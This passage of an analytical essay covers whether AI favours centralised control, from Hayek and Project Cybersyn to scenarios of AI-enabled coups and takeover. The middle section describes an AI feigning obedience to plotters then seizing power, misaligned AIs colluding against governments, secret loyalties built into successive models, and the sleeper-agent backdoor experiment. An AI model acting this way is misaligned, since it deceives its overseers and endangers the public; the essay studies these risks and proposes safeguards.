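Who has left may matter more. According to research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the decline is concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors have remained active. For now, that looks like the world Robbins describes, in which older experts maintain common knowledge. But people who might have become the site's next experts are no longer joining in.

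There is less evidence about Wikipedia. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it. This resembles the pattern on Stack Overflow, but an encyclopaedia can lose readers without losing knowledge, as long as enough editors remain to keep it up to date.

A fall in public contributions also doesn't prove that people are producing less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites that researchers cannot see. A programmer and an assistant may still solve the rare bug together, but the AI company may hold the only record of how they did it. The company could train its next model on the conversation, which would share the knowledge among its customers. But other programmers could not read the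 solution, correct it or use it to build a rival model, as they can with an answer on a public site.

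## Whether a single centre can gather and use everyone's knowledge

An AI company with a billion users may hold private records of how people fix software, price a roof repair or calm an angry customer. No government planner ever had comparable records. Economists have argued for a century about whether one centre could run an economy if it had enough information, and language models have revived the debate.

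### Hayek's argument

The dispute began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources sensibly. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and a planner can't tell whether steel is worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

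Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central board could have all the information needed to plan an economy. He granted that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but said an economy also depends on knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily, and they are lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on them.

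That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices provide just enough of this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin and buy substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone having to collect what they all know, and hardly any of them know why tin became scarce. Hayek compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

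Economists often summarise Hayek's argument as one about tacit knowledge, which people have but have not put into words or data. Hayek's essay doesn't use the term. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". In 1945 a planner would have struggled to learn about a half-empty ship, one of Hayek's examples, because such facts were scattered and short-lived. But anyone who saw the ship could have described it, and a booking system now records this information automatically. A banker's sense that a borrower is lying is much harder to record. AI could therefore gather much of the knowledge in Hayek's examples and still miss the kind Polanyi described.

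### Who should own the ovens

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rebuild Hayek's argument as a model of a firm. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Each café needs equipment, such as ovens, and effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People make this effort only if they expect a share of the profit, and their share depends on how well they would do if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns the ovens could carry on without the chain, and so has more reason to study the neighbourhood than a manager who owns nothing.

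When there are two cafés, who should own the ovens depends on two numbers. The first, *λ*, measures the gain from coordination. If *λ* is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés' ovens as when only that manager's ovens are available. The second, *α*, measures what a manager can achieve without headquarters. If *α* is 0.2, a manager working alone gets a fifth of the value that the same extra effort would produce with headquarters' help.

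The model divides the profit by imagining that the three parties join the business one at a time, in every possible order, and paying each the average of what it adds. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the orders, and so works alone. In a sixth of them the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining third the manager comes last. That last case is worth the same whoever owns the ovens, so it drops out of the comparison. If *v* is the value of extra effort with headquarters and one café's ovens, the rest of the manager's reward for that effort is:

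central ownership: *λv*/6

local ownership: *v*/6 + *αv*/2

Central ownership gives the manager more reason to work hard when *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the ovens, so if this condition holds, central ownership produces the larger total gain.

With *λ* = 2 and *α* = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6 and the condition holds. If *α* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.5 and the condition fails. Central ownership might still be better in that case, because although the managers would try less hard, headquarters would try harder, and its effort might matter more.

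In Hayek's case, nobody else can acquire a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the ovens are useless without it. A headquarters that owns both sets of ovens but has an agreement with only one manager can therefore run only one café. Owning the other ovens gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, and taking ownership away from the managers weakens their incentives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership is always better in this case.

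They argue that AI is removing that obstacle. Software can read old paper records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts and eye movements, and find patterns that no person could list, such as the signs of a fraudulent payment. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the ovens, local ownership no longer has an automatic advantage, and the comparison between *λ* and 1 + 3*α* applies again.

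A larger total gain can still leave someone worse off. In an example from *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018), a wholesaler and a retailer split a shop's revenue because each knows something the other doesn't. Digital tools then give the wholesaler everything the retailer knew about local customers. Sales double, and the total gain, after subtracting the cost of both sides' effort, rises by a third. But the retailer's share of that gain falls to zero, because the wholesaler no longer has to bargain and can pay just enough to cover the retailer's effort.

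### How much the centre can process

Even a headquarters that could obtain all this knowledge might not be able to use it. Hayek wrote that the problem was to use resources beyond "the span of the control of any one mind". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this limit by supposing that a chain has *N* similar managers and that headquarters can process information about only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be better if:

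*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and *α* = 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can process five cafés and 1.24 if it can process all ten. If *λ* is 2, headquarters must be able to process seven. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* because a model can read hundreds of pages at once, look up facts in huge databases and work faster as its software improves.

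The formula assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same *λ* regardless of which cafés are involved or how many. In a real chain, coordinating two cafés on the same street might save a lot, while adding a third in another country might save almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate *λ* or *α* for any actual business. Their model supports the claim that better information processing favours the centre, but a particular company can't use it to decide whether to take decisions away from its managers.

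### Evidence from retailing

Their best examples come from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its computers were generating restocking orders for each store. Central managers chose what every store would sell.

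Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on American retailing as a whole. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of sales and employment in 1977 but a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. Firms in other industries that invested heavily in information technology also tended to grow larger.

Almost all of this evidence concerns tills, satellites and databases that predate language models. The two companies show that a centre can take over decisions once it has suitable data, and Mrs. Fields did so with 1980s computers. The industry figures are less direct evidence because they measure how much the largest firms sell, and a large chain can still leave many decisions to its store managers. Chains may also have grown because they could buy more cheaply or build shops in more towns. In the one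 case where a language model ran a business, Anthropic's Project Vend, the model made some very bad choices and its small shop failed to turn a profit. That was in 2025, so it is poor evidence about today's models.

### Why control might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions dispersed. People may keep an advantage in work that depends on touch or reading a face, and in rare cases for which there is little data. Distance matters even if machines make every decision, because a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program gains from being close to the exchange. Machines also can't foresee every situation, so a local AI agent may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can also limit centralisation, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist.

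They expect most of the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves, although they think local decisions may work better during rapid change. But a legislature can keep the legal exceptions for as long as it likes, however inefficient they are.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of their paper, Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge will flow. A franchise's manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters has the harder skills of marketing and managing supplies. If AI can learn those skills, a restaurant owner could use it to forecast demand and plan stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also points to platforms such as Shopify, which give millions of small sellers tools for payments and deliveries but leave business decisions to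 the sellers.

In the café model, Goldfarb is describing a rise in *α*. With two cafés and *λ* = 2, central ownership is no longer certain to be better once *α* reaches a third. But with ten cafés and a headquarters able to process them all, *α* would have to reach about 0.82. The same improvement in AI might therefore break up a small chain but leave a large one intact. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can move outwards too, but they think the centre will keep its advantage wherever coordination matters enough.

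Goldfarb's examples also show more people making decisions while ownership stays concentrated. A seller on Shopify chooses what to sell but depends on one company for the shop's software, and a restaurant owner who rents a forecasting model depends on its supplier. Goldfarb recognises that the result depends on wide access and on competition between AI developers.

He is also wary of drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm. Mises's objection is one reason for caution. Walmart can plan its stock from one office partly because it buys goods at prices that many other firms have helped to set. A planner who owned the whole economy would have no such prices, and the café model doesn't show how to replace them.

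### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A planner can collect only knowledge that already exists. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses this as the main argument in its reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People didn't know they wanted a Walkman until they could buy one, so a planner with full access to the surveys would have cancelled it.

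People can also have all the facts and miss what follows from them. In a story by the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had everything she needed to make one at home for less than a dollar, but the idea had not occurred to her. An entrepreneur makes money by noticing such opportunities first.

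The Walkman is an awkward example for opponents of central control, since Morita overruled the rest of the company from the top. But Sony didn't need a rival's permission to try the idea, and customers were free to ignore it. A central planner could also run trials, perhaps by selling a new product in twenty towns, and AI could suggest more products to test. However, if the planner owned everything, nobody else could test an idea it had turned down. This is a good reason to have many independent owners, whether people or machines make their decisions.

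Cosmos Institute is less convincing when it argues that AI will never acquire some tacit knowledge. Its example is a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech that something is wrong. A model trained on records of such meetings would learn only from what somebody had chosen to record. Yet Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute answers that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while lending requires understanding people. That may be right, but a bank wouldn't need to reproduce its manager's intuition if payment records predicted defaults better than the manager could.

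### Project Cybersyn

Governments tried to use computers for planning long before language models. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide Soviet network, which the authorities turned down largely because of its cost. Chile built a much smaller one. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes it as an early computer network for managing the move from capitalism to socialism.

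Salvador Allende, a socialist who won Chile's presidency in 1970, quickly nationalised the large mining companies and dozens of other firms. Some of the managers his government appointed were unqualified or corrupt. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and modelled organisations on the human nervous system. Allende told Beer that the system he designed must decentralise control and give workers a part in running it.

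Medina explains how Beer's design was supposed to protect the factories' autonomy. Engineers would choose about five indicators for each factory, such as energy use or the share of workers absent, and set a normal range for each. Firms would send their figures by telex, a network of teleprinters, to a single mainframe computer in Santiago. The software would discard every figure within the normal range. If a figure fell outside it, the software would at first warn only the firm's own manager, who would have a fixed time to solve the problem. Higher officials would find out only if the manager didn't solve it in time. Beer called setting this time limit "designing freedom". The design was a partial answer to Hayek, because the centre would ignore most local knowledge and leave the person on the spot in charge unless a problem went unsolved for too long.

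The plans also included a program to simulate the economy and a control room with seven chairs facing screens. The simulator remained experimental, the control room never went into operation, and only the telex network came into regular use. Firms sent figures only once a day. The engineer who led the Chilean software team recalled that his office passed the results to the development agency without first warning the factories' managers, so the delay meant to protect them had no effect. Although the engineers had instructions to model each factory together with its workers, many talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never knew the system existed. By May 1973, it included about 27 per cent of nationalised firms to some degree, and these earned half of the sector's revenue.

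The network proved most useful in October 1972, when truck owners, shopkeepers and others went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a later book, describes twenty telex machines running at once in the command centre. Officials learned from about 2,000 messages a day where they could find fuel and trucks and which roads were open. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. The government survived the strike, and afterwards it received daily production reports with figures only a few days old, instead of waiting six months as before.

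Much of the testimony about the strike comes from people who worked on the project or for the government. It is also better evidence that the telex machines helped than that the computer did, since officials were mostly exchanging messages with people around the country who could see what was happening. Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is held by people on the spot would explain why those messages helped.

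Early in 1973, a Chilean news magazine called the system Beer's "big brother", and another told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. British publications also accused it of excessive centralisation. These critics greatly overestimated the system, which received a few production figures a day from some of the nationalised firms. But they had noticed a real weakness, because the factories' autonomy depended on officials choosing to respect the delay, and in practice officials bypassed it. Beer warned that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if a government took them without the rest of the design.

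The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and later dismantled the control room. Cybersyn's record doesn't settle whether computers can plan an economy. The project had by then lasted less than two years, amid runaway inflation, strikes and an American financial blockade, which could explain why it didn't rescue the economy. It succeeded during a strike, but it mostly monitored what existing factories were producing, whereas Mises and Hayek had asked how a planner could decide what factories ought to produce, and from which materials.

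During 1973, the repressive regimes in Brazil and South Africa, which did not share Allende's politics, invited Beer to build similar systems for them. A centre with enough information to plan well may also use it against the people it governs. Acemoglu (2023) gives the example of the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people. Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine, but used it to take as much grain as he could.

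## How a lead in AI could become lasting control

Several researchers argue that a company or government could turn a modest lead in AI into permanent control and become a singleton, the single top authority that Bostrom described. A singleton would have no rival strong enough to threaten it, and its rule could outlast any one person. Even Stalin, who had enough power to starve millions, had rivals abroad and needed officials and soldiers to carry out his orders. Within weeks of his death in 1953, his successors began releasing more than a million prisoners.

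### From a lead to a singleton

The argument is that AI speeds up AI research, which widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. The leader would then gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. Rivals would be unable to catch up, and the leader's control would eventually become permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in an argument like this does not support the rest. The whole sequence can be unlikely even when every step looks plausible. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it would be about 3 per cent.

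AI can speed up AI research dramatically only if it does most of a researcher's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why that could cause a sudden jump. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. The computation used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. Improvements after training, such as teaching models to use tools, added roughly another factor of three, so training was in effect growing more than 30-fold a year. This growth hardly changes the total amount of research while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals that of people, the total starts to grow at AI's pace.

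A lack of thinking must also be the main limit on research. The same paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and particle physics and drug development less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research falls between the two groups. A model could propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but developers would have to test the promising ones on scarce chips.

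If AI research does speed up, a lead that stays the same in months becomes larger in capability. If a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months later, and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/*D*). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 3.2. If capability doubled every month, the factor would be 64. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because a company whose AI can complete tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as powerful.

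The gap can also shrink. If progress later slowed to one doubling a year, the same six-month lead would amount to a factor of only 1.4. A leader would therefore have limited time to use its advantage, unless it could hold its rivals back.

To gain a decisive advantage, the leader in AI would have to turn its research ability into weapons, hacking or political influence faster than anyone could respond. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert, all working day and night. Even so, it would start with a small share of the world economy. According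 to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter.

To keep rivals from catching up, the leader would have to outgrow them or stop them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligence might prevent others from building powerful AI, or develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. That country might also sustain much faster economic growth than its rivals. But an advantage is not enough by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, which the Soviets did with help from spies.

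To keep control permanently, a regime would have to survive the problems that have ended others, such as the ruler's death, quarrels among supporters and popular revolt. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely. They add that if the ruler held only one country, other countries could still intervene. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes permanence in its definition, which requires that a small group disempower most people in a way that becomes "structurally entrenched". A government that lets AI allocate hospital beds, but can take back that task, is far from meeting that definition.

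### An AI that rules and people who rule through AI

In a post introducing their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare two ways of reaching the same result. In an AI takeover, people build a superhuman AI that has its own aims and takes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, the superhuman AI takes power for a small group that controls it.

A coup could happen whether or not the AI is aligned. If the AI only pretends to obey the plotters, they could seize power at first and then lose it to the AI.

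Two rival AIs would not necessarily prevent lasting control. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers a world in which American and Chinese forces both depend on badly misaligned AI. The two systems might cooperate to disempower both governments even if they had different aims, much as Colossus and Guardian do in Jones's story.

Some people doubt that the distinction is useful. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about concentrated power, records two objections. The first is that most takeovers would involve both ambitious people and ambitious AI, so observers at the time might not know which kind they were watching. The second is that whoever won, humanity would already have lost most of what made its future valuable. Both may be true, but the distinction still matters for prevention, because testing whether an AI obeys its instructions does not stop a president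 from giving it harmful ones. Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by AI.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Dictators have always needed other people. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, lists censors, police officers, analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom might steal, leak or conspire. The most capable are also the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is well placed to overthrow the government. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal people over talented ones, and have governed badly as a result.

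AI could free a ruler from this choice if it were capable and loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues consider this most dangerous in armed forces, where loyal robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A head of state might demand military AI that follows their orders even when those orders are illegal, and competition with other countries could rush the decision. AI workers could also keep offices and factories running during a general strike. After a coup, the ruler could replace even the supporters who made it possible.

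An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public or its buyer while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might object. A chief executive could have one generation of AI build a secret loyalty into the next, which would then pass it on. Eventually an army or government might install a system without knowing whom it really served.

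The report cites experiments with "sleeper agents" as evidence that hidden aims are possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that testers can miss a hidden behaviour, but reacting to a date is far simpler than sustaining a political conspiracy over several generations of AI.

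The remaining danger is that only a few people could have access to the most capable AI. This could happen if development becomes too expensive for most companies, a government merges the leading projects, or executives restrict a new model on security grounds. Such a restriction might be sensible, since a model that is good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands. But it would leave the few people with access far better equipped than the courts, journalists and legislators meant to check them. They could also use the model to secretly make other AI systems loyal to them, or to plan how to replace officials.

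Davidson and colleagues propose different protections against each danger. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent teams check it for hidden loyalties, and give several outside groups access to their best systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person could command enough of it to seize power. The researchers admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while working toward a coup. They hope some would survive and others would discourage the attempt by making success look less likely.

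### Whether a company could overpower a country

Cotra suggests that if one company's model, such as Claude, became much better than all the others, nothing else might be good enough to check it. People might then have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". AI can already find weaknesses in important software, so developers need AI to find and repair them first. Banks may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

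The company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government, which would come to depend on a system that might be more loyal to the company than to the law. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Cotra presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast AI improves. When she wrote, the leading companies had been within a few months of each other for about two years.

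She is wary of relying on several equally capable companies for protection, because a close race leaves each less time to make its AI safe. She would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check that they did both. The requirement to sell would leave companies with less exclusive access to their models, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

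Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly rely on private AI firms for security. These governments are still far from depending on a single supplier.

### Estimates of the danger

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought published in November 2026, puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The author, who posts under the name nonplus, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

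Most of these outcomes involve heads of government. In one of the two most likely, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. The leaders of AI companies account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government.

The author describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because readers can change the parts they disagree with. The 23 per cent is conditional, so someone who accepted it but thought the conditions had only an even chance of being met would put the combined probability at about 11.5 per cent. The estimate also assumes that alignment has succeeded, so it excludes the separate risk of AI takeover.

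Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger group, 272 experts, about a much broader danger. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise.

The experts gave "power centralization" a severity of 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest of 24 risks and just below the top score of 3.49. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 18.0 per cent, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical steps against it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

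This 18 per cent covers more than dictatorship. The study included any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that distributes benefits unfairly, which could mean the ownership of a few very profitable companies. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to institutions. Two experts could therefore have given the same probability while imagining very different events. Saeri and colleagues caution that the averages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The study does show that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond a few researchers at Forethought.

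### Can governments stop it?

A government can cut off a company's electricity, seize its computers or arrest its executives. Its army is also far stronger than any company's guards, which is why the Forethought estimate gives company leaders a fairly small share of the risk.

But a government must recognise the danger in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by squeezing the events of a century into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had only a day to decide, they would probably have chosen a riskier course. AI advisers could help a government think faster, but elections, hearings and court cases would still take time.

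Governments may also choose not to act. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This is evidence that the government regulates AI companies lightly in ordinary times, but it is weaker evidence of what a president would do if he learned that a company was building its own weapons.

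Government intervention offers little protection when the head of government is seizing power. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or partly, than to be overpowered by them. That would stop an ambitious chief executive but might give a president exclusive access to the best AI. Other institutions, such as courts and legislatures, would then have to resist. Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three researchers, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that these institutions can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. She also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

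### Why a lead might not last

AI developers find it hard to keep their methods secret. Rivals can study published papers and the answers a leading developer's models give, hire its employees, or steal its files. This helps explain why the leading companies have stayed so close in capability.

But leaks take time. If capability doubled every month and a rival needed three months to copy each advance, the leader would stay eight times as capable. If the leader kept its best model private, competitors also couldn't learn from its answers. A thief who stole the model's weights could match its ability at once, but would still need enough chips to run it at the same scale. Leaks are therefore good protection against a lasting lead when progress is slow, but poor protection if it becomes very fast.

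Physical production may be harder to speed up. An AI can design a drone in minutes, but someone must still mine the metal, build the factory and test the result. Davidson and colleagues reply that plotters might not need to build an army, because they could hack or command military robots already in service. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

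That reply holds only if armies have already given such machines a large role, and governments can decide against doing so. It is also more convincing for one country than for the world. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI, to gain its factories and armed forces. But other countries would still have their own armies, and some would have nuclear weapons.

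AI may also be less dependable than a dictator expects. Gunitsky recalls a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, who trusts nobody and uses machinery to extend himself throughout his capital. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to plot against him. A real ruler who replaced all the officials with AI would have to trust the AI and anyone able to alter it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, adds that activists can use AI to organise and to expose corruption. But AI would help them less if only the ruler had the best models.

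### Concentrated power without catastrophe

A country or company could become very powerful without making people's lives permanently worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI is not the same as permanently losing power, since people may keep the right and the means to take those decisions back. A widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control also does not prove that the controls are inadequate, because they may have started with a wide safety margin.

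Power could also concentrate in groups larger than a dictator's circle. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers a world in which automation enriches the owners of capital, or one country's citizens come to dominate everyone else. It finds both benefits and drawbacks to having powerful people with many different values. Some writers argue for deliberately creating a single centre of power to keep dangerous AI under control.

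The usual reply is that a well-meaning central authority can make mistakes, and that nobody could correct them if it had no rivals and its subjects couldn't remove it. This objection concerns permanence more than power, so an elected world government that voters could dismiss would be less worrying than a smaller regime that nobody could ever remove. It is hard to know in advance which arrangements will stay reversible, because a ruler who intends to leave office and one who doesn't may ask for the same emergency powers.

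### What AI company leaders have said

OpenAI's founders discussed the danger from the beginning, in emails that Elon Musk's later lawsuit made public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with several others that December.

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a proposed for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He said OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI company DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear, but objected that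 the proposed terms would let Musk become a dictator too. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final system. The negotiations failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

These emails are better evidence of sincere fear than a press release would be, because they were not written for the public. But everyone in the negotiation also had a stake in limiting someone else's control, and could most easily see the danger of a dictatorship when another person would be the dictator.

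Altman has repeated the warning often in 2026. In February, he said that concentrating all AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. Shubham (2026), in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*, reports that in April OpenAI published principles in which it promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar warning about control by a single company, and points out that OpenAI keeps its own models closed.

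Altman's preferred remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI, which also suits a company that sells that access. Even if a billion people use a model, a few executives can still decide how to train it and when to withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its principles, which state that wider access is not enough unless more people also take part in governing AI.

In August, Altman linked the fear of rule by a few people to the fear of rule by AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* (2026) reports that he worries both about AI escaping human control and about people so frightened of this that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this to refer to Amodei, his rival at Anthropic, who favours more government regulation. Altman said people should "deeply control the future" instead, and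 that "society and the model will evolve together".

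## How human-machine symbiosis and the global brain are meant to work

Altman's wish for society and AI to evolve together has precedents from the early 1960s, when two American researchers described how a person and a computer might become partners. Later writers extended this idea to all of humanity, arguing that a network of people and machines could be highly intelligent without anyone in charge.

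### One person and one computer

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way. He distinguished this from using a machine only as a tool, and from a mostly automatic system in which people do whatever jobs the engineers failed to automate.

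In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded what he did at work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by looking for information or plotting graphs. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over background noise, but each experimenter had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer within a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

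If a computer had done all that preparation instantly, Licklider could have worked nearly seven times as fast, since only 15 per cent of the time would have remained. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate and that keeping the record had taken up much of his time. But he drew a plausible division of labour from the log. People would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. They could also play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

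Licklider also wanted computers to respond fast enough to expose flaws in a person's reasoning and help them work out what to ask. In 1960, someone with a problem might spend a day explaining it to a programmer, then wait another week for a long sheet of numbers.

Licklider conceded that machines would eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and described symbiosis as a "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

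Licklider's forecast weakens the case for symbiosis as a permanent protection against rule by machines. People keep their place in his partnership because they are better than machines at certain tasks, but language models can already do some of those tasks, such as proposing hypotheses. If machines became better at all of them, people would need some other basis for staying in control, such as the law.

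His design also kept computing fairly centralized. A large computer was too expensive for one user, so he imagined "thinking centres" that many people would share by wire, with a network connecting the centres.

### Changing how people work

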